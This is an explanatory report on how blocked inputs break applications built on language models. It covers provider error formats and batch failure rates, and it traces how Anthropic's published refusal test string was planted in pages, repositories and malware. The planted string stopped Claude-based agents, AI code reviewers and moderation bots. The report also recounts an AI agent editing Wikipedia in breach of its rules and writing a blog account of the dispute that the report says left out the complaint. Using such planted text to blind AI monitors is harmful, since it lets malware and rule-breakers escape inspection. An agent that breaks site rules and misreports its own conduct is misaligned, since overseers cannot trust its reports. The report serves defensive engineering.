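# How blocked inputs can disrupt applications built on language models

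## What an input filter does and what the application receives

An input filter is a rule, a trained classifier or a second model that checks the text sent to a language model and can stop the request. Providers, the companies that sell access to language models, run these filters on their own servers, and developers who build products on the models often add more. When a filter stops, or blocks, a request, the application receives an error, a status code or a cut-off reply instead of an answer.

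A person who meets a block in a chat window can reword the question or give up. Much of the software that now calls language models runs unattended, sending a request and passing whatever comes back to the next step. If the text in the request came from a stranger, the stranger has some influence over whether the software works at all. Security engineers use the term denial of service for making a system unavailable to its legitimate users. The familiar method is to flood a server with traffic, but a block requires only flagged text, meaning text that causes the filter to stop the request containing it. That text can be harmless in itself.

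### A claim document on its way through

An insurer's customers send in accident reports, repair invoices, doctors' letters and police statements. A program extracts the text of each document and sends it to a language model, with instructions to write a five-line summary and name one of four queues: motor, property, injury or investigation. A second program reads the queue's name and files the claim in that queue. A chain of automated steps like this, in which at least one step waits for a model's answer, is called a pipeline. The insurer is invented, but the responses it receives below are the ones that providers document.

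For each document, the program first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive in one request: the insurer's instructions, the text of the document and perhaps earlier letters about the same claim. It sends the context to the provider's API (application programming interface, the agreed format through which one program uses another), where the input filter examines it. If the context passes, the model generates a reply in tokens, which are small units of text, and a second filter may inspect the tokens as they appear. The program receives a record with separate fields for the text of the reply, the reason generation stopped and the number of tokens used. It copies the text into the claims database, picks out the queue's name and moves on to the next document.

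The insurer wrote the instructions, but someone else wrote the document, perhaps a garage, a hospital or the other driver's lawyer. Material in the context that comes from anyone other than the application's operator or the user making the request is untrusted content. The insurer cannot avoid it, because the application exists to read other people's documents. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions) routinely read files, web pages and messages whose origin and integrity nobody can guarantee.

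### How a filter reaches its verdict

Zhou and colleagues sort filters into rules, classifiers and reasoning models, and describe what each computes. They study monitors that approve or stop an agent's next action, but filters on ordinary requests use the same designs.

A rule-based filter extracts fixed features F(c), such as keywords, from the context c and applies a hand-written test g to them, giving the verdict v = g(F(c)). Customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running hosted models, can write rules of this kind. One example in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* is a filter on the word "background", which would catch a harmless sentence such as "Some additional background information." Rules are fast and predictable, but they match a word regardless of why it is there, so a rule against the name of a poison will stop a farmer's claim for cattle poisoned by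 it.

A classifier is a model trained to turn text into a score, and the filter blocks text whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* gives worked examples. For each category of harm, the filter computes two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for the severity of the harm, and rates each as negligible, low, medium or high. In one example, a developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful remarks to make to the universe after stubbing a toe. The reply gets a harassment probability of about 0.72, which counts as medium. At the strictest threshold, the filter blocks the reply and the program receives nothing. The same reply would pass at the most lenient threshold, which blocks only high scores.

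Whether Google's filters consider severity depends on how an application accesses its models. The Gemini API filters content based only on the probability that it is unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first is milder but might well have the higher probability of being unsafe. Injury claims contain many sentences like these. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on current models, but protections against the most serious material, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the reply through an ensemble of classifiers.

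The remaining design gives the text to a second language model along with a written policy. That model writes an analysis followed by a verdict, and a program reads the verdict. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, includes an example that uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model. The sample policy treats requests for credentials or secret keys as violations and requires the model to return its decision in a fixed format. A reasoning model can consider context, such as whether a toxicology report is attached to a claim as evidence rather than as a recipe for poison. However, the main work can't start until this extra model call finishes.

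### Why providers filter, and what they catch by mistake

Providers accept this disruption because they expect some requests to be dangerous enough to justify it. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for a 2025 model, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that more capable models need stronger protection against misuse. Its filters check both inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop extended work that could take someone from start to finish towards a catastrophic weapon, but not general scientific discussion, teaching or commonly available information. Zhou and colleagues explain that a separate filter adds to training by making an explicit decision about one concrete case, whereas training shapes the model's general conduct.

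A harmless request that the filter judges harmful is a false positive, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that these occur. Encoded data and very intricate instructions can trigger the classifiers because they resemble attempts at disguise. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still warned that its classifiers may interrupt legitimate security work such as malware analysis. Filters can also block ordinary commercial queries. In June 2026, a developer posting as dw-eastwind (2026) reported that Azure's filter had blocked a user's request for a gas detection tube, a standard product for monitoring workplace air, on a quotation system for industrial safety equipment.

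None of these documents gives a rate of false positives, but Anthropic's pricing offers indirect evidence. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those were biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. Anthropic did not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity or the catch-all category of general harms, which suggests that harmless requests are blocked more often in those two categories.

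### Blocks and model refusals

A language model can also decline a request itself, which is called a model refusal. The model writes a sentence or two saying it cannot help, and the application receives this as a normal reply. The distinction matters to a programmer because a block, which comes from the filter rather than the model, may leave the usual place for the reply text empty.

The providers' terms make blocks easy to confuse with a model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the API reports a block with the stop reason `refusal`, while a model's own refusal arrives as standard text. OpenAI's *Get a model response*, by contrast, describes a record in which a content item of type `refusal` holds the model's own explanation for declining, and blocks appear elsewhere, under error codes or as a reason why the response is incomplete. If someone moves the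 insurer's pipeline from one provider to the other and keeps a check for the word "refusal", the pipeline will be checking for the wrong event.

The response also depends on when the filter acts. If Anthropic's filter acts before the model produces anything, the list that should hold the reply is empty and the count of output tokens is zero. The request still counts against the customer's rate limits. If the filter acts while the reply is streaming, the application has already received some text, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as incomplete and discard. The insurer, for example, could receive two grammatical and plausible lines of a five-line summary, without the part about the disputed injury.

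Other providers handle blocks differently. OpenAI may delay a stream while it runs additional checks, and if a check fails, no tokens appear. But for customers with an agreement that OpenAI keeps none of their data, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an error can arrive mid-stream. Google's older interface, generateContent, reports blocked prompts and blocked replies in different fields. When a filter blocks the prompt, Google returns an explanation under `promptFeedback` and no candidate replies. When a filter blocks the reply, Google returns a candidate with a reason for finishing but no content.

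### What a blocked call returns

The five large providers each report a block differently, and Google does so in two ways. According to Microsoft, Azure returns an error that names the category of harm, whether the filter blocks a prompt or a reply. *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*, a third-party study guide from Open Exam Prep, describes blocked replies differently, with the call succeeding and an empty string replacing the offending text. The table follows the study guide for replies, but developers on Azure would do well to test both cases.

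| Provider | Status | Field to read | Reason given | Partial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success (HTTP 200) | `stop_reason` is `refusal` | Policy category and explanation in `stop_details`; both can be null | None before output begins; otherwise a fragment to discard |
| OpenAI | Error (HTTP 400 for `invalid_prompt`), or an incomplete response | `error.code`, or `incomplete_details.reason` | Generic (`invalid_prompt`, `content_filter`) or by subject (`bio_policy`, `cyber_policy`) | Possible if the error arrives mid-stream |
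| Azure (Microsoft, Open Exam Prep) | Prompt: error (HTTP 400). Reply: success | Prompt: error code `content_filter`. Reply: `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | Category that triggered the filter | Offending text emptied |
| Google, Interactions API (Google) | Error (HTTP 400) | `error.code` | `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` | Blocked content withheld |
| Google, generateContent (Google) | Success | Prompt: `promptFeedback.blockReason`. Reply: `finishReason` | A code such as `SAFETY`; sometimes unspecified | Content field cleared |
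| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Success | `stopReason` is `guardrail_intervened` | Only in the trace, if the customer has switched it on | A preset message stands in for the reply |

A developer who reads one provider's documentation carefully can still miss some codes. OpenAI's reference lists 21 error codes for a response, but `cyber_policy` appears only in the separate guide to cybersecurity checks. The Bedrock row describes a customer-configured guardrail, but AWS's *MessageStopEvent* also lists `content_filtered` as a valid stop reason, so a program that checks only for `guardrail_intervened` can miss a case.

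### Where code that expects an answer goes wrong

Programs commonly tell success from failure by the HTTP status, a number that the server attaches to every response. Codes in the 200s indicate success, and codes in the 400s and 500s indicate failure. A block reported as a success therefore doesn't trigger the usual alarms. Anthropic warns developers about this, and adds that in a batch job (many requests submitted together for later processing) a blocked item comes back marked "succeeded". If the insurer processes its documents overnight, its dashboard may show no errors in the morning even though some of the summaries are blank.

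An application can easily return a blank reply when an input is blocked. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* includes a sample program for assembling long replies. It takes the text from the response, or an empty string if there is none, and requests a continuation only if the reply reached its length limit. If a block occurs before any output, this code returns an empty string and raises no error. Another sample in the same guide has a branch for blocks, so the fault lies more in how easily programmers leave that branch out than in the guide's advice. In 2025 Anthropic documented a fixed test string that triggers a block, which developers can use to check how their applications respond. Anthropic also suggests sending a blocked request to another of its models.

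Code that doesn't check whether a response contains a reply can crash when an input is blocked. *ValueError*, a report by stijnstroobants, a user of the content management system Drupal, describes this happening with Google's Gemini. Gemini blocked a prompt and returned no candidate replies, and the Drupal module threw an exception when it tried to read the parts of a single candidate. The proposed fix was to check for an empty list. In the insurer's pipeline, such an exception is at least visible. But if the program processes documents in a loop and nothing catches the exception, the loop stops and every claim after the blocked one is delayed too.

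Developers can also mistake a block that arrives as an error for a technical fault. OpenAI's general guide to error codes attributes bad-request errors to a malformed request or a missing parameter, and advises checking the encoding, format and size of the data. It does not mention content blocks, yet blocks have reached developers as bad-request errors. In the OpenAI forum thread *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a developer using a 2024 model reported receiving status 400 and the code `invalid_prompt` for code files the developer described as non-sensitive. A post from August 2025 in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* contains the same code from GPT-5. The message accompanying the code does mention a possible policy violation, but if software records only the status and the error's type, `invalid_request_error`, an engineer won't see that message and may spend hours looking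 for a fault in the file format.

The error code also doesn't prove that the document caused the error. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's services returned unusually many `invalid_prompt` errors for about an hour and a half. OpenAI's incident report, *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026), gives no cause. An insurer that permanently rejected every document that drew this error would have rejected valid claims that night.

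Bedrock's form is the hardest to notice, because the application still receives text. In AWS's example, a customer has forbidden the topic of heavy metal music, and a request for a playlist returns "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music" in the output field as a message from the assistant. A check for an empty reply would not catch this. The insurer's program would store the insurer's own preset apology as the summary of the claim, and the second program would search that apology for the name of a queue. Checking the stop reason would catch the block, but a business that handles personal data may also see `guardrail_intervened` on usable replies in which the guardrail has only masked names and e-mail addresses. To tell the cases apart, the insurer has to switch on the trace, which contains the unmasked values and must itself be protected.

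If the program still has no queue name after all this, it can fail open or fail closed. A fail-open system lets an item through when a check does not finish, and a fail-closed system holds it back. The insurer's pipeline is fail-open if it sends unlabelled claims to the motor queue for routine payment, where a claim that belonged with the investigators may be paid without anyone having looked for fraud. It is fail-closed if those claims wait for a clerk. Every claim is then inspected, but honest customers wait as well, and enough blocked documents will fill the clerk's day. Zhou and colleagues found the same dilemma when they capped the number of tokens a filter may spend on its analysis. Failing open allowed unsafe actions through, and failing closed denied service to legitimate users. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when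 review is unavailable. An insurer has to weigh delayed payments against missed fraud. If the programmer never thought about blocks, the way the code handles a missing value determines whether the pipeline fails open or closed.

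## How one flagged passage blocks a whole request

An input filter passes or blocks the whole context at once. The insurer's instructions, a clerk's question and a letter from the other driver's lawyer reach the filter as one body of text, and if the filter blocks it, no part of the request gets an answer. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connectors (links to services such as e-mail), so text that a user never typed can cause a block.

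A filter that read only the typed message would be easy to evade, because someone could put a dangerous question in an attachment and ask the model to answer it.

Suppose a filter checks all the text in a model's context together. A clerk's harmless request passes by itself, but the filter blocks it when the context also contains an outsider's document. The clerk gets no answer, and rewording the request may not help while the document remains. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) presents denial-of-service attacks that exploit a filter's false positives to block legitimate requests.

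In the simplest case, the filter would also block d alone. But f(m) and f(d) can both be 0 while f(m + d) is 1. For example, a pesticide's safety sheet and a claims handler's question about how much of "the product" would kill a calf may each pass separately, but combined they amount to a request for the lethal dose of a named poison. An insurer that screens each document on arrival would miss cases like this.

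Anthropic's response doesn't include a field identifying the passage that triggered the block. A programmer who learns that the filter blocked a call under the policy category "bio" still has to work out which document was responsible.

### Who can write into the context

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists four places where outsiders' text commonly enters a prompt: input fields, retrieved documents, tool outputs and shared conversations. Uploaded files and web pages are also common entry points. The damage depends on who can add text in each place and whose requests then include it.

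The insurer is most exposed through uploaded files, which can be written by people with no account on its systems. If the program sends each document in its own request, a flagged file blocks only the summary of that file. This can still delay someone who didn't write it. For example, a flagged invoice from a garage can hold up a driver's payment.

A flagged document in a shared collection can affect many more people. Some applications use retrieval-augmented generation, where the application fetches documents that match a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. If the collection includes wiki pages and support tickets, anyone who can edit the wiki or open a ticket can add text to it. When a document is flagged, the application fails to answer questions that match it. A flagged ticket about windscreen claims would disrupt questions about windscreens but leave the rest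 of the service working, so the operator might take a while to notice.

An agent that browses the web reads whatever a site's owner and commenters have put on a page. If one passage is flagged, any user whose agent opens the page can have their request blocked, even if the page's author doesn't know them and means no harm. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained in a quote published by SC Media that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post.

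Tool results contain a lot of text that nobody wrote for a model. A server log may record the addresses that visitors request and the names they type when a login fails, so a stranger can write to the log without gaining access. Error reports often quote the input that caused the error. A flagged passage in this text can block requests from the operator's own engineers and security analysts, perhaps just when they have asked a model to explain what the stranger did.

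In a shared chat, the application sends the conversation's history with each new request. One participant's flagged message can therefore stop the assistant for everyone, and the block can recur for as long as that message stays in the history.

Prompt templates are the fixed text that an application wraps around each request, with gaps for details such as a customer's name. A flagged phrase in the fixed text can stop the whole application, while a flagged entry in one customer's profile affects only that customer. Developers write most of the fixed text themselves, but the tools they connect to an agent add names and descriptions that other people wrote. When requests are blocked for extracting the model's reasoning, Anthropic advises developers to check the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) and tool descriptions for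 the wording responsible.

### Forty documents in one call

Suppose the insurer now puts forty documents in each call, so that it pays for its long instructions once instead of forty times. Suppose also that the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents, so each has a 0.995 chance of passing. If the documents pass or fail independently, all forty pass with probability 0.995^40, or about 0.82. The other calls, about 18%, fail with no attacker involved.

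On a day with 4,000 harmless documents, the insurer makes 100 such calls. About 18 of them fail, which leaves about 727 documents without a summary. If the insurer had sent the documents one at a time, it would have lost about 20. Nearly all the extra losses are documents the filter would have passed.

The table shows the share of calls that fail, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the false-positive rate per document and n is the number of documents in a call.

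| Rate per document | 10 documents per call | 40 documents per call | 100 documents per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 55.4% | 86.7% |

An attacker can block a call without relying on the filter's mistakes by planting a document that the filter flags whatever surrounds it. The other 39 documents in the call are then not processed either. If 100 of the day's 4,000 documents were planted this way and fell into calls at random, they would block about 64 of the 100 calls.

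The 18% figure assumes that a mistake on one document doesn't change the chance of a mistake on its neighbours. In practice, mistakes often share a cause, such as a subject or a turn of phrase. If the insurer sorts its post so that similar documents go in the same call, the wrongly flagged ones collect in a few calls and fewer calls fail. In the extreme case, the filter would flag every document in a failed call, and only 0.5% of calls would fail. If no call contained more than one wrongly flagged document, 20% of calls would fail.

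The calculation also assumes that the filter blocks a call exactly when it would block at least one of the documents alone. A keyword rule works that way. A classifier that scores the whole text may not, since thirty-nine harmless invoices could lower the score, and two borderline passages could together raise it.

### Harmless requests blocked after Fable 5's release

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the model's new filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned the filters conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. In its own apps, a blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, but an application that calls the API gets no answer unless its developer has set up a similar fallback.

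The 5% figure is hard to compare with the insurer's 0.5% because it counts sessions, which may contain one question or hundreds of steps, and includes correct blocks. Claburn (2026) reported for The Register, in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, that Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request to quantify refusals, so the rate of false positives remained unclear.

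An average can also hide users for whom the model hardly works. Claburn quoted a bug report by Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, which is part of the Gates Foundation. Famulare wrote that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the filter acted on the first turn of "essentially every session" on his account, including one in which the only user input was "hello!". Other users filed reports about editing a security architect's résumé and about laboratory management software.

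The filter was probably triggered by text sent along with the greeting, not by the greeting itself. Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, reports in its post *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) that Famulare concluded the filter was scoring the material Claude Code sends with every request: its system prompt, its tool descriptions and the names of connected servers. One of Famulare's servers had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name. This is one user's inference from six consecutive sessions, but it would explain why such a harmless message failed. In that case, m is the greeting and d is the text that the software added.

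An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows that Fable 5's filter wrongly blocked questions in some subjects far more often than in others. The test took the first fifteen questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and sent each question separately. The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them all. It blocked all fifteen questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and eleven of the fifteen in virology. It blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

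The test is small and several of its subjects are close to what the filter targets, so the 36% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic. The pattern is more informative because it contradicts the independence assumption. With a filter like this, an insurer's requests might almost never fail on motor claims but fail constantly on medical letters.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar pattern in results from professional evaluators. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported blocks on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted every block as a failure, as it would be in an application without a second model,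 Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93% to 56%.

Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are likely to be harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

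Not every change made the filters more lenient. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, within days of the launch, Anthropic promised to make a previously hidden restriction on AI-development requests visible and to return a reason through the API. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported way around its filters. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked this workaround but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

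The larger reductions came later. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its tests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters than on Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described such interventions as a major complaint among developers. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to intervene than those on its Opus 5 model.

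If the insurer's assumed false-positive rate fell by 85%, from 0.5% to 0.075%, the share of forty-document calls that fail because of a false positive would drop from 18% to 3%. Someone could still stop a call by planting a document with text that the filter is right to block.

### A word in a repository's history

Checks unrelated to safety can cause the same failure. OpenClaw is an open-source tool that runs AI agents continuously. In April, Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped letting customers use such outside tools on flat-rate subscriptions. Customers could still use Claude through these tools, but had to pay by usage. To enforce that rule, Anthropic had to identify which requests came from outside tools.

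Users then reported on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the name OpenClaw alone could disrupt Claude Code. One user had created a new code repository and mentioned the name in a commit message, the short note that programmers attach to each recorded change. When the user opened Claude Code and typed only a greeting, the session disconnected immediately and the usage meter went to 100%. A second user tried this and did not lose their allowance, but received an HTTP 400 error with a message about having run out of extra usage. Another commenter pointed out that the name was in the repository's history, which Claude Code reads on its own, and not in the prompt.

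These reports are forum posts, and their results varied. Several people could not reproduce the problem, and one had been managing an OpenClaw installation through Claude Code for weeks without trouble. Another thought nothing had happened, then found a charge of $0.20 for the single prompt. The reports are good evidence that some check reacted to repository text, but they do not show how often this happened or exactly what wording triggered it.

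Commenters quickly noticed that someone could exploit this on purpose. Maintainers who disliked AI-written contributions could put the name in their project's documentation or commit history, and anyone who opened a copy in Claude Code might lose the session. If a project automatically sends every proposed change to an AI reviewer, any stranger could disrupt the review by including the name in a proposed change.

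Anthropic acknowledged a closely related bug, in which a file name associated with Hermes, a similar agent tool, moved customers onto usage-based billing. A commenter quoted an explanation that attributed the bug to the detection of outside tools and the way Claude Code copies a repository's status into the system prompt. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as trq_, announced full refunds for everyone affected, plus credits equal to a month's subscription. The announcement did not mention OpenClaw. Thariq also admitted that Anthropic's support process had no way to get a bug this complex to its engineers.

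## A documented test string that stopped Claude

The name OpenClaw seems to have disrupted Claude Code by accident. Anthropic had also published a test string designed to cause a block, intended for developers checking their own software. It consisted of a readable label followed by a long run of random-looking characters. Until the spring of 2026, anyone who could get it into Claude's context had a good chance of stopping Claude from answering.

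### Why Anthropic published it

Developers who write code to handle blocks need a way to trigger one for testing. Provoking a real block means writing something that breaks the provider's rules and sending it from the company's own account, and a filter that blocks the text now may let it through after retraining. In 2025, Anthropic put a test string in its documentation on blocked streams and told developers to send it as a prompt. Nick Frichette explains that the string let developers test their handling of blocks on demand, including the awkward case where a block cuts a reply short.

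The documentation described a prompt that a developer sends deliberately. But the filter checked the whole context, so the string also stopped Claude when it appeared in a file or web page that a stranger had written.

The test string was as well suited to sabotage as to testing. It was short enough to paste almost anywhere, and a moderator would have had no obvious reason to delete it. An attacker who used it also didn't have to find harmless text that a filter misjudges. A garage that wanted to delay an insurance claim could have copied the line from Anthropic's website into the small print of an invoice.

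### Security researchers take notice

Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original post about the problem. On 20 January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, wrote that the string broke Claude. Even giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what it was seemed to cause a block. A developer who asked Claude for help with Anthropic's instructions for handling blocks could therefore trigger one.

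Moratti also pointed to a second documented string, which tests how applications handle redacted reasoning from the API. This string worked much less reliably in Frichette's limited tests. Moratti expected people to hide such strings in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or to use them against scrapers that collect web pages and pass them to Claude.

Clawdbot, the assistant framework later known as OpenClaw, had a countermeasure by the next morning. Clawdbot connects a model to WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and other messaging services, so people other than its owner may be able to write into the context. Clawdbot's developer, Peter Steinberger, made the change on 21 January, and a coding session published on Traces reproduces it. Before Clawdbot sends a message to an Anthropic model, the new code replaces any copy of the string's readable label with an altered version marked "redacted".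 The text then no longer matches the test string, but a person reading the transcript can still see that something was there.

Clawdbot applied the replacement only to the user's current message, not to older messages or to web pages and files that the agent fetched while working. Steinberger also added an automated test, which sent a message containing the label, asked for the word "ok" and checked that the conversation could continue. But the test gave the label a new random ending instead of the documented one. Anthropic's filter would probably have allowed that text anyway, so the test could pass even if the replacement code failed.

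Frichette's article appeared the same month, and PentesterLab's *Research Worth Reading Week 04/2026* (2026) recommended it to people learning web security. Frichette argued that the risk came from applications that put strangers' text into a prompt without safeguards, not from a vulnerability in Claude. Because only Claude reacted to the string, an attacker could also use it to find out whether an application ran on Claude, and then use that knowledge to prepare other attacks.

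Frichette also described a customer who plants the string in their own sessions. If the application uses a bot running on Claude to check customers' conversations for rule violations, the string blocks the check, and the customer escapes enforcement.

Olejnik argues in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that automated assessments have the same weakness. Suppose a company uses an agent to assess source code from outside suppliers. A controlling program sends the code to a model, and the model's reply determines which checks to run and in what order. If a comment in the code contains the string, the model never replies. The controlling program then has no list of checks, so it runs none and collects no evidence.

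The company might still notice if the program reported a failure, but Olejnik warns that the record of the stop can look like a normal completion. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 shows how this could happen in Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. When a filter blocks a turn, the stop reason can be `end_turn`, which normally means the model has finished. A developer who reads only that field will count the blocked assessment as completed. Olejnik notes that ordinary text on sensitive subjects can also stop a model, but less predictably, because the result depends on the provider's policy and the surrounding text.

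### A blog that turned Claude away

The blogger Aphyr was getting a lot of spam written with language models and tried to reduce it by adding the string to every page of the blog. When someone then asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it.

In Aphyr's tests, Claude often read a stored copy of a page, shared with other users, when its output indicated that it was downloading the page. A newly added string therefore had no effect until the stored copy expired, which Aphyr expected to take a few days. Asking Claude for an address it had never accessed avoided the delay.

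The string also had to be inside the HTML tags that mark a passage as computer code. It seemed to have no effect in an ordinary paragraph or in the page's header. A reader reported that the string had done nothing on their own sites, where they hadn't used code tags. Aphyr gives no reason for this. Claude's browsing tool may have converted each page to plain text before the filter checked it. Such converters often drop the header and alter some punctuation in ordinary prose, but they leave code as it is. A filter that required an exact match would then find the string only in the code.

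Other people copied the idea. On 13 February, cerement (2026) posted both of Anthropic's strings on a personal page in *of agents and refusals*, remarking that the trick had circulated a couple of days earlier. A programmer on Hacker News had added the main string to a public code repository, saying they had "no clue if this is useful".

Neither blogger measured whether the string kept anything away. It could only affect a Claude session that read the page. A crawler that copies pages to train a model doesn't send them to Claude, so the string would not have stopped it. Much of the spam may also have come from programs that used another company's model or never read the blog.

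### An agent's talk page on Wikipedia

The most detailed description of the string disrupting a working system comes from the affected AI agent, which was built on Claude. The agent ran a Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist and published a blog. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account began editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and forecasting, and created several articles. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch. On 6 March, volunteers flagged the agent's work, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI. An editor then posted the test string on the account's talk page, a public page for messages between editors. The agent stopped responding, and another editor formally blocked the account from editing.

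*The Refusal String Attack*, by TomWikiAssist, describes how the failures looked to the operator. A scheduled program regularly started the agent, and every session that fetched the talk page failed. The program received no error message, so the failures looked the same as a timeout, a rate limit or an ordinary bug. The logs did show violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the first remedy was to remove Wikipedia from its list of goals.

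Sessions kept failing. The string was still in the context that the program had saved from earlier runs, which probably explains why avoiding Wikipedia didn't help. The search for the cause took twelve hours, according to the blog. The operator, whom the blog calls Bryan, then changed the software to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the saved context. The agent also submitted a fix to NanoClaw, the framework it says it ran on. That fix checks the results of web searches and page downloads, which Clawdbot's January change did not cover.

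Within about a week, the editor who had blocked the account asked what the agent's purpose was, and it replied at length. Someone posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent then complained on its talk page that the use of the string was harassment. TomWikiAssist's *The Interrogation* (2026), a post from 12 March, says the string doesn't affect the agent's responses. This contradicts the account of the string ending the agent's sessions, unless the operator had made the fix in between. The Wikipedian reports that an editor who searched the operator's public code found signs of such a change.

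The agent's blog is a weak source for the details. A language model wrote it about its own dispute, and The Wikipedian notes that it left out the complaint. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the agent says it had been editing for weeks, but The Wikipedian reports that volunteers flagged it within days of its first edits. The two accounts also disagree about the software, which The Wikipedian identifies as OpenClaw. The operator did not answer The Wikipedian's questions, so the blog is the only source for the twelve hours of debugging. The agent's first silence may also have had another cause, because the formal block came soon after the string. The code change is better evidence, since the operator would have had little reason to remove a string that did no harm.

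### Malware and retirement

Moratti's prediction about malicious programs seems to have come true. Frichette's article lists one real-world use of the technique, in malware labelled "vibe reversing", a term for taking programs apart with an AI model's help, but doesn't describe the sample or report whether the string protected it. On Hacker News, a commenter who had seen many puzzle authors plant such strings in hacking competitions said models carried on regardless.

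The string had stopped working by May 2026. Frichette marked the article as deprecated and added a note that Anthropic had patched the behaviour. By 13 May, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer included the string. A Hacker News user who tried it on Claude Opus 4.7 found that the model continued the conversation and could repeat the string. If the string did silence the Wikipedia agent in early March, it still worked at least six weeks after Moratti's post.

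Anthropic's November 2026 documentation doesn't include a replacement. Developers can still save a blocked response and feed it to their own code, but the saved response may go out of date. One from 2025, for example, would lack the policy category and explanation that Anthropic has since added, so a test based on it would pass without checking whether the application reads those fields correctly.

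Retiring the string removed the easiest way to cause a block on purpose, but the filters still respond to other text. In June, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) described a malicious software package that used weapons-related text to cause a block.

### How it compares with the EICAR file

A commenter in *blocking claude*, a Tildes forum discussion of Aphyr's idea, compared the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test a scanner without using real malware. Spam filters have a similar test text called GTUBE. Like Anthropic's string, both are fixed, public and safe to handle, and they produce a false positive on purpose.

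The EICAR test and the refusal string differ more in their consequences than in how they are delivered. TomWikiAssist says that people run the EICAR test on their own computers, while someone else plants the refusal string. This is only partly right, because a stranger can send someone an EICAR file too. An antivirus program typically isolates the flagged file and goes on to the next one, so if one of forty invoices in a folder is an EICAR file, the other thirty-nine still open. In one of the insurer's forty-document calls, the test string in a single invoice would have prevented the other thirty-nine from being summarized.

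An application built on a language model needs a document's contents to do its job, so it can't discard a flagged document the way an antivirus program can discard a file. Someone has to find the flagged passage, remove it and send the request again.

The string is also harder to find. An antivirus alert usually identifies the file, but Anthropic's API did not show where the string was, and an engineer who pasted the suspect page into Claude to ask what was wrong with it would have caused another block.

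Deleting the string automatically, as the Wikipedia agent's operator did, is a reasonable fix for an application that summarises web pages, since the summary loses nothing. But a tool that looks for malware needs to record that the string was there, as Clawdbot's replacement text did, because the string is a clue that someone wanted to avoid inspection.

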